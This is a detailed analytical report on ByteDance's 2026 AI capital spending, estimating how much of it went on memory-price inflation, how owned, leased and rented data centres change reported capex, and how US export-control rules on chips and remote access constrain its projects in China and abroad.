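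If ByteDance had instead settled the plan in early autumn, before the fourth-quarter price rise, the shortfall would be about 21%. The plan's date therefore matters almost as much as memory's share of the spending, and no report dates the plan more precisely than late 2025.

### Microsoft's estimate

Microsoft has given its own figure for the effect, so w and p don't have to be guessed separately. In April, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said it expected to spend $190 billion on capex, including roughly $25 billion (13%) from higher prices for memory chips and other components (SiliconANGLE, 2026). At the old prices, the same purchases would cost $165 billion. That makes wp 25 ÷ 165, or about 0.15, the same as in the example where memory was 15% of the bill and doubled in price.

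If ByteDance's costs rose in the same proportion as Microsoft's, higher prices would take up about 26 billion of its 200 billion yuan, or two-thirds of the 40 billion yuan increase. The remaining 14 billion would buy about 9% more equipment than in the December plan. According to CFO Dive, Microsoft restated its outlook in July as about $175 billion because a change in lease accounting moved some data-centre leases out of capex. If higher prices still account for $25 billion of that, their share rises to 14%, which would be about 29 billion yuan for ByteDance.

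ByteDance's costs have probably risen by more than Microsoft's, though. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) reports that several American cloud companies had signed multi-year agreements that restrict price rises, and TrendForce expected increases from the third quarter onwards to fall mainly on customers without them. ByteDance is not reported to have signed such an agreement before July. It also rents nearly all of its data-centre space in China, so servers and their memory make up a larger share of its capex than they do at a company that builds its own data centres. Hood also gave the estimate in April, before most of the year's memory purchases.

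So 9% more equipment than planned is probably near the top of the range for a budget of exactly 200 billion yuan. The source's "growing commitment to AI" may have been mostly a willingness to carry out the December plan at the new prices. But Feng reported *more than* 200 billion yuan, and each additional 10 billion would raise the increase in equipment by four to five percentage points. If Microsoft's ratio applied, 220 billion would buy about 19% more equipment than planned.

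### Why memory cannot explain $70 billion

Bloomberg's upper figure of 476 billion yuan is almost three times the December plan. For memory prices alone to explain that increase, they would have to rise tenfold if memory was 22% of the original bill, or about fourteenfold if it was 15%. The quarterly forecasts imply that DRAM prices roughly quadrupled during 2026. Even if ByteDance had paid the year-end price for all its memory, the purchases planned in December would have cost only about 265 billion yuan, or $39 billion.

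Most of a $70 billion outlay would therefore have to be for more equipment, a much larger expansion than the one in Feng's budget. If 47% of it went on memory, 252 billion yuan would be left for everything else, compared with about 125 billion in the December plan. ByteDance would be buying roughly twice the planned volume, or 2.6 times using Microsoft's ratio.

The same arithmetic makes the $100 billion (about 680 billion yuan) that ByteDance discussed for 2027 look less impressive. In August, TrendForce expected memory to reach 68% of large cloud companies' capex in 2027. At that share, ByteDance would have about 218 billion yuan left for everything else, less than the 252 billion left from $70 billion in 2026. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast of 2027 memory sales, so 68% is probably too high, but much of the apparent growth between the two years could still come from higher memory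 prices.

### What ByteDance can do about the cost

In July, ByteDance signed a five-year agreement worth more than $7 billion with ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM manufacturer. IT之家's *消息称字节跳动与长鑫存储签署为期五年、价值超70亿美元的内存采购协议* (2026) attributes the news to three people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters. Spread evenly, the agreement is worth about $1.4 billion, or 9.5 billion yuan, a year. On the estimates above, memory would take 50 billion to 94 billion yuan of a 200 billion yuan budget, so CXMT would supply between a tenth and a fifth of ByteDance's memory by value.

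CXMT already listed ByteDance among its end customers, according to The Next Web's *China’s CXMT wins a reported $3bn memory deal with Tencent* (2026), so the agreement extends an existing relationship. CXMT's share of the world DRAM market grew from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). Two new factories, in Shanghai and Hefei, are meant to double its capacity to more than 600,000 wafers a month. But volume production in Shanghai will not start until 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*, and Tencent also has a deal for about 20 billion yuan of CXMT's chips.

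CXMT is a Chinese supplier, but it was evidently charging close to the world price in the second quarter. TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026) reported a gross margin of 87%, which means production costs were only 13 yuan for every 100 yuan of sales. The deal mainly gives ByteDance a more reliable supply.

Guaranteed supply may be worth more to ByteDance than a discount. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that manufacturers were restricting shipments, and that industry sources expected supply from leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters. This is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's expectation that server memory output will grow in 2027, unless the sources meant the supply left for buyers without contracts. If they did, ByteDance has more reason to sign contracts.

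ByteDance appears to be seeking long-term contracts for server DRAM. *Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance reportedly seek 10-year DRAM deals* (Wang, 2026) reported that the three companies wanted such contracts with Samsung and SK Hynix, some of them running to 2035. These contracts commonly last three to five years and include price bands and advance payments, according to a UBS note quoted in The Standard's *China's CXMT wins 20 billion yuan memory supply deal with Tencent*. A price band protects the buyer if prices keep rising, but it also sets a minimum. If DRAM does get cheaper from 2028, a company that agreed in late 2026 to buy until 2035 could pay more than the market price for most of the contract.

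ByteDance could also buy memory early. One server manufacturer in Shenzhen had booked a year's worth of memory by January 2026, according to Wccftech, and distributors were asking customers to pay in advance. TrendForce found in July that even cloud companies with enough memory for the rest of 2026 had good reason to stock up for 2027. Stockpiling raises this year's spending without adding computing capacity this year, so if ByteDance did it, its 2026 servers account for even less of the increase than the formula suggests.

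The remaining option is to use less memory. TrendForce reports that cloud companies have been fitting some servers with 32- or 64-gigabyte modules instead of 96 or 128. ByteDance's engineers can also save some memory through software. The 8-bit numbers that Jiang and colleagues used to speed up Douyin's advertising model take half the space of 16-bit ones, so the same HBM can hold a model with twice as many parameters.

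## Data centres that ByteDance owns, leases or rents

ByteDance builds data centres and fills them with its own servers. It also leases space and power for its servers in other companies' data centres, and pays to use other companies' chips over a network. The mix affects how much of its spending counts as capital expenditure.

### One data centre, three ways to pay

Two real sites give a rough idea of what ByteDance would pay for 100 megawatts of AI computing in China. The industry measures data centres by the electrical power their equipment can draw.

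ByteDance's own $614 million data centre near Datong, in the northern province of Shanxi, will hold 15,604 server cabinets of 12 kilowatts each, according to the South China Morning Post. That is about 187 megawatts, at $3.3 million per megawatt. The price can't include AI servers, because it comes to only $39,000 per cabinet, which would pay for at most one or two AI chips.

The other is a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that the 221-megawatt campus cost $8.4 billion including chips, or $38 million per megawatt. At these prices, a 100-megawatt data centre would need about $0.3 billion of buildings and $3.5 billion of equipment.

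| How ByteDance gets 100 megawatts | Capex | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the data centre | $3.8 billion | Electricity, upkeep |
| Leases the space and buys the servers | $3.5 billion | Rent, electricity |
| Rents the chips | None | Fees of at least $0.7 billion a year |

The fee in the last row would only recover the provider's equipment costs over five years. The real fee would be higher, since the provider also pays for the building and electricity and wants a profit. ByteDance gets the same computing in all three cases, but its capex ranges from $3.8 billion to nothing. Its profit would differ much less, because $3.5 billion of servers with a five-year life also cost $0.7 billion a year in depreciation.

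Building and leasing differ by only about 9% here, but the gap would be wider if equipment were cheaper. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the hardware for a 400-megawatt American data centre at just over $5.6 billion, or $14 million per megawatt. At that price, a Datong-style building would be about a fifth of the total. So leasing data centres probably makes ByteDance's capex 10–20% lower than if it built them all itself, and renting chips makes a much bigger difference.

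Lease accounting complicates the comparison because a long lease can appear on the tenant's balance sheet as an asset, and some companies include such leases in the capex they announce. This is how an accounting change could reduce Microsoft's outlook by about $15 billion in July. ByteDance hasn't published how it accounts for leases, so either of the May figures could include some.

### A fifth of China's capacity

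SemiAnalysis's September 2026 study, which mapped more than 1,000 sites, is still the most detailed estimate of ByteDance's data centres. Everlyn and colleagues covered over 60 operators and tried to identify the tenant of each building. For the leading operators, they also used data on customer mix. They found more than 24 gigawatts of capacity in China. ByteDance occupies about 5 gigawatts of that and rents nearly all of the space it uses. Projects with delivery dates would add about 20 gigawatts to the national total, and companies have announced another 30.

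SemiAnalysis sells its building-by-building data, so few outsiders can check it. Goldman Sachs gave a higher national total, forecasting that China's data centres would reach 30 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2025. Its total may be higher because it includes the electricity needed for cooling. If Goldman's figure is more accurate, ByteDance's 5 gigawatts would be about a sixth of the country's capacity.

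ByteDance's reliance on landlords is unusual for a company of its size. The largest cloud companies worldwide own the buildings that house more than half of their capacity, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TechInsights' *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators*. In China, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu use both their own data centres and leased ones, while Huawei builds almost all of its own, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026). At Datong's price per megawatt, the buildings for ByteDance's 5 gigawatts would have cost about $16 billion, and landlords would have paid nearly all of it.

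Baxtel's directory *Shanxi Data Center Market* lists 13 ByteDance sites in the province, more than any other provider has there. These may be individual buildings, and the Datong project alone has six data-centre buildings and an integrated facility. The whole project is 187 megawatts, less than 4% of ByteDance's estimated capacity in China, so the company could own it and still rent nearly all its capacity.

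### The landlords

ByteDance's known landlords in China include VNET and Chindata. VNET and its competitor GDS, the only Chinese data-centre landlords listed in the United States, signed 1.3 gigawatts of large orders in the first half of 2026. But Everlyn and colleagues estimate that the two have won barely a third of the orders from ByteDance and Alibaba since 2024. Most of those orders went to companies that publish less information, such as Chindata, which serves ByteDance at a campus near Datong.

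The largest single reported order went to VNET. *Vnet is said to secure data centre deal with TikTok owner ByteDance* (Cao and Cai, 2026) cites unnamed people who put the order at about 500 megawatts of data centre capacity, partly for the Doubao chatbot. At the end of September 2025, VNET had 783 megawatts of such capacity in service, and customers were using 582. The order was therefore about two and a half times VNET's spare capacity, and VNET would have to build most of the space.

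The Ulanqab campus in the worked example belongs to VNET. Epoch AI believes the chips inside are Huawei's and thinks ByteDance may own them. Epoch expects the campus to grow by 479 megawatts by the third quarter of 2027, which is close to the size of ByteDance's order, though that may be a coincidence. The expansion would cost about $18 billion. If the chips are ByteDance's, most of that would be ByteDance's capex, equal to more than half of its 200 billion yuan budget for 2026. Leasing this much space commits a company to very large equipment purchases, even though the lease itself may never appear in its capex.

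ByteDance may also be starting to build more. In June 2026, it looked for contractors to test its self-built data centres, with 22 to 60 megawatts of equipment per building, according to 钛媒体's *字节跳动发布自建数据中心机房综合测试服务供应商意向征询*.

In September, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance had a far bigger plan, to add another 5 to 6 gigawatts in Ulanqab. Accounts of that report disagree about who would build the capacity. 鞭牛士Bianews wrote that ByteDance was negotiating with local data-centre providers, which suggests leasing. 青橙财经's *“Token之都”为什么是乌兰察布* (2026) described a new ByteDance campus and said the company had registered four wholly owned subsidiaries in Inner Mongolia that year, with combined capital of 4.5 billion yuan (about $660 million). At Datong's prices, that would pay for roughly 200 megawatts of buildings. The subsidiaries could raise more money, but their existence doesn't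 show that ByteDance will build the campus itself.

Five gigawatts of data centre capacity would cost about $190 billion at Epoch AI's figure for cost per megawatt, so ByteDance would need almost three years to pay for it even at $70 billion a year.

### Why racks stand empty during a shortage

Ulanqab appears to have spare data-centre capacity. Goldman Sachs counted about 12.5 gigawatts of commitments there, but only about 1.2 gigawatts were running, at 66% utilisation, according to a summary of its report in 虎嗅网's *我的五线老家成了“Token之都* (2026). Zhang's *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* (2026) gives a similar figure for the city's main technology zone, where 460,000 of 720,000 racks (64%) are in operation.

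Yet Alibaba's data centres in the same city ran out of capacity after demand jumped in late 2023, according to Caixin Global (2026). Wang Zhaoyang, who runs Alibaba's data centres, said in August 2026 that none of the company's AI chips were idle.

This is largely because older space doesn't suit AI servers. *大厂涌向乌兰察布，AI如何改变了数据中心这门生意？* (陈, 2026) reports that the average rack in a traditional cloud data centre draws 10 to 15 kilowatts, while AI racks are moving towards 100. A 100-kilowatt rack uses as much electricity as seven to ten older ones and gives off the heat in one spot. A hall may have enough power in total but lack the cabling and cooling to support a few dense racks. Everlyn and colleagues trace the problem to the industry's history of renting small amounts of space to many customers, before a few AI companies began asking for whole campuses.

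Location also affects how useful a data centre is. TechRadar reported that developers had designed many of China's newer data centres for large-scale training, which can happen far from users, but that demand had since moved towards answering requests quickly. Even a modern, well-located data centre needs chips, which export controls have made scarce.

ByteDance benefits from heavy price competition among developers, and Goldman's analysts warned that so much construction at once could push rents down further. But many of the Ulanqab projects are still going through preliminary paperwork and will not open before the end of 2027. Cheap space is therefore plentiful, but companies usually have to order space for the newest servers in advance.

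Chinese developers routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in less than a year, according to Everlyn and colleagues. BloombergNEF expects China's working data-centre capacity to more than double in five years, according to The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026).

### Projects outside China

ByteDance needs data centres abroad partly to store TikTok users' data and partly to use Nvidia chips that it can't install in China. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the Financial Times expected ByteDance to lease more overseas capacity as a backup if it couldn't get such chips in China.

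**Thailand.** In May 2026, Thailand's Board of Investment approved an 842 billion baht project by a TikTok subsidiary. The Next Web (2026) converted this to roughly $25 billion, while *TikTok to invest over $26 billion in Thailand data infrastructure expansion* (Khaosod English, 2026) used a slightly different exchange rate. The project is presumably the $25 billion Southeast Asian commitment Asia Tech Review mentioned. ByteDance had earlier pledged $3.8 billion, then about $8.8 billion over five years. If the new investment is also spread over five years, it averages about $5 billion a year.

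Most of TikTok's newly approved investment in Thailand is probably for equipment, since the board also approved another company's 200-megawatt data centre, in one of TikTok's three chosen provinces, for just $1.46 billion. TikTok's project covers servers, data storage and processing for users in the region, so it mainly supports the app, although the same servers could run AI models. It is less clear who owns the buildings. The Nation's *BOI approves TikTok's $3.76 billion data centre investment* (2025) described the original project as placing servers in data centres in the same three provinces, which sounds like leased space. Free Malaysia Today's *TikTok gets nod to invest US$3.8bil in Thailand data project* (2025) gave 2026 as the expected start of that service. The new approval brings a five-year tax exemption but doesn't show that TikTok has spent the money.

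TikTok announced a €1 billion ($1.16 billion) data centre in Lahti, Finland, in April 2026. It is due to open by 2027 with 50 megawatts of capacity and could grow to 128, according to The Next Web (2026). The site is part of Project Clover, a €12 billion programme to keep European users' data in Europe. Even at 50 megawatts, it would cost much less per megawatt than the Ulanqab campus, and that lower cost fits data storage better than AI training.

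TikTok's first Finnish data centre, in Kouvola, was due to open by the end of 2026. Fortune (2026) mistakenly placed the second centre there. TikTok works with the developers Hyperco and DayOne in Finland. BusinessWorld's *TikTok to build a second billion-euro data center in Finland* (2026) quoted a former minister who hoped the owner of the first site would reconsider having TikTok as a tenant. Finland's defence ministry had approved the investment in 2024 without telling politicians. Until the Finnish sites open, TikTok keeps its European data in Norway, Ireland and the United States.

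ByteDance is working with a cloud company, Aolani, on an AI project in Malaysia that would install about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips at a cost of $2.5 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in March by The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). The chips would support research outside China and growing demand from users worldwide.

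Aolani appears to be buying the hardware, in which case ByteDance's payments would be fees. But Aolani had only about $100 million of equipment at the time, according to Awesome Capital's *ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* (2026), a repost of a news story. To buy 25 times as much, it would need outside money, perhaps including advance payments from ByteDance. The plan may also now need a US licence. ByteDance also leases space at a Bridge Data Centres campus in Malaysia, where it is the main tenant.

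**Brazil.** The most expensive site is a campus in the north-eastern state of Ceará. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) estimates its cost at $39 billion, for 200 megawatts at first and close to 1 gigawatt eventually. At full capacity, that is about $39 million per megawatt, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Ulanqab with chips included, so the total almost certainly covers several years of servers as well as buildings. At that price the site is likely to be used for AI, though TikTok could use it too.

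字母榜's *字节在巴西找到乌兰察布* (2026) reports that construction of a data centre has started at the port of Pecém in Brazil, with ByteDance as the developer and the Brazilian company Casa dos Ventos as its energy partner. It is not clear who will own the buildings. The site is in an export zone where companies avoid import duties on hardware, which is a large saving because servers make up most of the cost.

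In Norway, ByteDance leases a data centre from Green Mountain for TikTok and rents AI chips from Nscale, a British cloud company. The Nscale deal is the best-documented example of ByteDance renting computing. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) describes a $105 million loan Nscale took out to finance 2,304 B200 chips for a contract with Spring, a Singapore company that the Financial Times identified as a ByteDance subsidiary. Nscale pays for the chips and ByteDance pays Nscale, so none of the $105 million is ByteDance's capex.

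The fees were about $24 million in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Nscale's largest customer, which the company's filing doesn't name, paid about $73 million. By December, Nscale had agreements worth about $3 billion with several Chinese companies, including ByteDance's leases in Norway and Iceland (EconoTimes, *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements*, 2026). The ByteDance rentals are now in doubt because Nscale has to apply for a US licence to continue them (Faisal, *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*, November 2026).

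ByteDance also has plans in Australia, and TikTok's American service runs in Oracle's data centres in Texas.

### Why these sums are not one year's capex

The headline figures for these projects add up to about $68 billion, but most of that money either falls outside 2026 or isn't ByteDance's capex. Its closeness to the $70 billion that Bloomberg reported is a coincidence.

| Project | Headline figure | What could count in ByteDance's 2026 capex |
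|---|---|---|
| Thailand | $25 billion | Servers delivered in 2026 |
| Lahti, Finland | $1.16 billion | TikTok's own spending in 2026, but not a developer's |
| Aolani, Malaysia | $2.5 billion | Nothing, if Aolani owns the chips |
| Ceará, Brazil | $39 billion | Early construction, if ByteDance pays for it |
| Nscale, Norway | $105 million | Nothing |

Early in 2025, Data Center Dynamics described ByteDance's reported plan to spend $7 billion that year on access to Nvidia chips outside China. "Access" can mean buying chips or renting them, and only the purchases would be capex. Adding the $7 billion to a capex figure could therefore count purchases twice and wrongly include rental payments.

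The overseas total will probably keep growing. If overseas leasing by the large Chinese cloud companies does double to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, as Everlyn and colleagues forecast, the Brazilian campus alone could supply almost half of the increase, provided ByteDance leases it and the developers finish it by then. (ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026) misread the forecast as a doubling from 4 gigawatts.)

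The forecast leaves out the hundreds of thousands of GPUs that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers, a business SemiAnalysis had covered in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025). Nscale's loan works out to about $46,000 per chip. At that price, 200,000 rented GPUs would be about $9 billion of hardware, all of which would count towards the capex of the companies that own the chips.

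## What US and Chinese rules allow ByteDance to buy and use

ByteDance can lease data centres in many countries, but it needs permission from the US, China or both for many of the chips it wants to put in them. The US controls advanced chips worldwide, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan, because they depend on American technology. China controls what its companies import. Since 19 November 2026, the US rules have also covered chips that Chinese companies rent rather than buy. Renting had been their main way around the earlier restrictions.

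The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers these export controls. Which controls apply depends on what ByteDance or its supplier is doing.

| Transaction | US rule in December 2026 | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a chip into China | Licence needed; BIS considers the H200 case by case | Chip performance and destination |
| Selling a chip to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary | Licence needed anywhere in the world | Chip performance and the parent's headquarters |
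| Letting a Chinese company use chips remotely | Licence needed above a set amount of computing, except for recommendation systems | Customer's headquarters, amount of computing and purpose |
| Making a chip that a Chinese company designed | Manufacturer must presume that an advanced chip needs a licence unless it can show otherwise | Manufacturing process, transistor count, memory and the designer's headquarters |

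The rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a US export licence for China, as do some slower chips that pack a lot of computing into a small area. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying that by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The newer B200 has a TPP of 36,000.

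### The H200

Until January 2026, BIS's default was to refuse licences to export chips as fast as the H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced this default with case-by-case review for some chips exported from the US. Qualifying chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, meets both limits, while the B200 meets neither.

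Sellers also have to certify that the US has enough supply, and a third party in the US has to test the chips, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The other conditions include checks on the customer and safeguards on remote access, which could restrict what ByteDance does with the chips because Volcano Engine has outside customers.

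Washington had approved H200 sales, but Beijing also had to let the chips in, and in May it still hadn't. The Chinese government wants the country's technology companies to depend less on American suppliers, and every H200 they buy could be a lost sale for Huawei or another Chinese chipmaker. But Chinese factories can't make enough AI chips to meet demand, so keeping the H200 out probably leaves ByteDance with less computing power in total, as well as a larger share of domestic chips.

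Feng reported that ByteDance had given domestic chips a larger share of its budget. Pressure from Beijing could explain the shift, but so could ByteDance being unable to get the foreign chips it wanted, so the report doesn't show how much of the shift was voluntary.

A lot of spending depended on Beijing's decision. Reports put ByteDance's planned H200 order at either 20,000 chips or 100 billion yuan, which would buy about 700,000. By TPP, 20,000 H200s are equivalent to about 8,800 B200s, a quarter of the planned Malaysian project with Aolani, and 700,000 are equivalent to about 308,000 B200s, more than eight times that project. The smaller order would suit a company testing how reliably it could get the chips, while the larger one would have changed ByteDance's whole budget.

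By December, reporting on Chinese companies' Nvidia plans was mostly about chips abroad. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story that ChinaTechNews reposted on 2 December, calls rented overseas capacity a crucial workaround for Chinese AI developers and doesn't mention any H200 deliveries to China. This is indirect evidence that large deliveries probably hadn't begun, since losing chips abroad would have been a smaller problem for ByteDance if it had been receiving hundreds of thousands of H200s.

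### Buying through a foreign subsidiary

ByteDance can't avoid the licence requirement by buying the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore or Thailand. The requirement applies to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a country on the US arms embargo list ("Country Group D:5"), which includes China.

Some companies may have acted for about a year as though this requirement had lapsed. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia might then have used their subsidiaries to get advanced Nvidia chips without licences, including chips from Blackwell, the B200's generation.

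BIS (2026) issued guidance on 31 May stating that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied. A BIS spokesperson said it dated from 2023. Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that lawyers considered the guidance more a clarification than a new restriction. Beijing still criticised it.

The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using their existing chips until further notice. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, pointed out that BIS had not defined the term. If any ByteDance subsidiary had bought Blackwell chips without a licence, it could not be sure it qualified.

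### Renting chips over a network

ByteDance could still rent chips after the May guidance. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, BIS concluded in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules. BIS reasoned that nothing was exported because the chips stayed in the provider's data centre and only the results went to the customer. Chinese companies could therefore rent thousands of B200s in Malaysia or Norway, even if they couldn't buy them.

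BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closed most of this route. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. BIS will consider applications case by case and may approve some.

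"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is 333 B200s or 758 H200s. The B200s would cost about $15 million at the roughly $46,000 per chip implied by Nscale's loan.

A cluster of that size could still train a useful small model. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, three times as many as running the model, so a model with 20 billion active parameters would need 120 billion operations per token. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, 333 B200s would do about 300,000 trillion operations a second. That is enough to train on 2.5 million tokens a second, or about 19 trillion in 90 days.

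But ByteDance rents on a much larger scale. The 2,304 B200s that Nscale financed for ByteDance in Norway total 83 million TPP, almost seven times the threshold. The 36,000 planned for Malaysia total about 1.3 billion, or 108 times the threshold.

Spreading the chips over many small data centres might not keep ByteDance below the limit. The Malaysian project would have to be split between more than 100 sites, and BIS counts together any "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly, so splitting them between unconnected sites would make training impractical. Answering users' requests is easier to divide, because each request can run separately. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's December findings,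 reports that Chinese developers may move training to China and run their models overseas. They would still need licences for any large group of linked sites.

### What happens to existing contracts

A data centre that was already providing this much computing to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise it must stop or, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions". This threat matters most to providers that want to keep growing. A company like Nscale needs a steady supply of Nvidia chips for all its customers, so it has a strong reason to give up a Chinese contract if BIS refuses a licence.

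The rule also covers a change of use. A provider that bought chips for a European customer needs a licence if it later wants to rent more than the threshold to ByteDance, even if someone else originally exported the chips. Some shipments that were already on their way on 19 November are exempt if they arrive by 21 December.

The legal position of older contracts is less clear. Morrison Foerster found that the rule includes "contestable" statements about whether earlier data centres serving Chinese customers had complied with the law. According to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026), Nvidia warned its customers that the rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. Some customers may drop those clients without waiting for a licence decision.

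The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold or the way it adds sites together. Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider commenting on both.

### The exemption for recommendation systems

The new licence requirement for remote use doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops and social media companies, because BIS says they don't pose the same threat to national security. Few Chinese companies stand to gain as much from this exemption as ByteDance, whose main business outside China is TikTok's feed and the advertisements in it. Renting chips to rank videos should still be possible without a licence, but renting them to train Doubao or Seedance above the threshold would require one.

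That distinction may be hard to check. The same GPU can rank videos in the evening and train a language model overnight, and ByteDance's newer recommenders use some of the same techniques as language models. BIS expects data centres to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, so a provider relying on the exemption would presumably need a way to know what ByteDance ran.

The exemption also seems to cover only remote use. BIS presents it as part of the control on remote use, not of the older rule for companies with Chinese parents. A TikTok subsidiary apparently still needs a licence to buy H200s for its own servers, even if it will use them only for the feed.

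### ByteDance's capacity abroad

A separate part of the November rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk that chips will be diverted from these countries "higher than normal". Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

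ByteDance has large projects in Thailand, Malaysia and Brazil, three of the five countries. Bringing in chips for these projects now requires a licence, even if a local developer owns the building and another company buys the chips. An American cloud company could install chips in Malaysia without that licence, but it would need a licence to rent ByteDance more than 12 million TPP for anything other than recommendations.

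TikTok's Finnish data centres should be largely unaffected by the AI chip rules, which don't cover ordinary processors or storage drives. Much of the Thai project may also consist of ordinary servers. The Malaysian project with Aolani is far more exposed because it is designed around B200s and is in one of the five countries.

The rule probably had little effect on ByteDance's 2026 capital expenditure, since it came into force with six weeks of the year left. Losing access to rented chips would not in itself reduce capex in 2027. Capex would rise if ByteDance replaced them with its own servers in China, but it would stay the same or fall if the company couldn't find enough chips to buy, even with plenty of money in the budget.

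### What the companies have said

The day before the rule took effect, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China." According to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion by Reuters' conversion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers.

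Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, which would also reduce its planned capital expenditure. Chan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* that Alibaba was still working out how the rule would affect its expansion abroad.

Two unnamed people told Reuters that ByteDance, too, was moving part of its 2027 Nvidia budget to domestic chips. It planned to spend more on chips it designs itself while continuing to buy from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker. None of the three companies shifting their budgets had decided how much to move, because they didn't know how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. ByteDance did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

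Three people also told Reuters they expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. If they are right, the $100 billion that ByteDance reportedly discussed for 2027 looks less likely than it did in August. They were describing the whole industry, though, and ByteDance's demand for computing has been growing unusually fast.

### Making chips that Chinese companies design

Chinese companies that design their own AI chips still need a factory to make them. The most advanced factories belong to TSMC and South Korea's Samsung, which rely on American technology and therefore must follow US rules.

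BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* set up the current system in January 2025. A manufacturer must presume that any chip it makes with an advanced process, roughly the 16-nanometre generation or newer, is a data-centre AI chip and therefore needs a licence for China, unless it can show that the chip isn't one.

One way to overcome the presumption was to have an approved packaging company confirm that the chip had too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* gives a limit of 35 billion transistors for chips shipped in 2027, rising to 40 billion from 2029, provided they contain no HBM. The H200's processor has about 80 billion transistors and is packaged with HBM, so a comparable Chinese design would fail both tests.

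The November rule removed some of these options for designers that are based, or whose parent company is based, in countries subject to the licence requirement. Reuters reported that TSMC had then suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and was steering those designers towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes. These processes are old enough to fall outside the presumption, but a chip made with them would be much slower or use far more electricity than one made with a modern process.

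This limits how quickly ByteDance could replace Nvidia's chips with its own designs. China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, has also had trouble expanding its output, so Huawei, Cambricon and ByteDance may compete for the same production capacity.

### The argument over remote access

Supporters of the November rule argue that chip controls make little sense if a Chinese company can use the same chips over a network. BIS (2026) said in a press release that the rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to the rule's text, models trained on controlled chips could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

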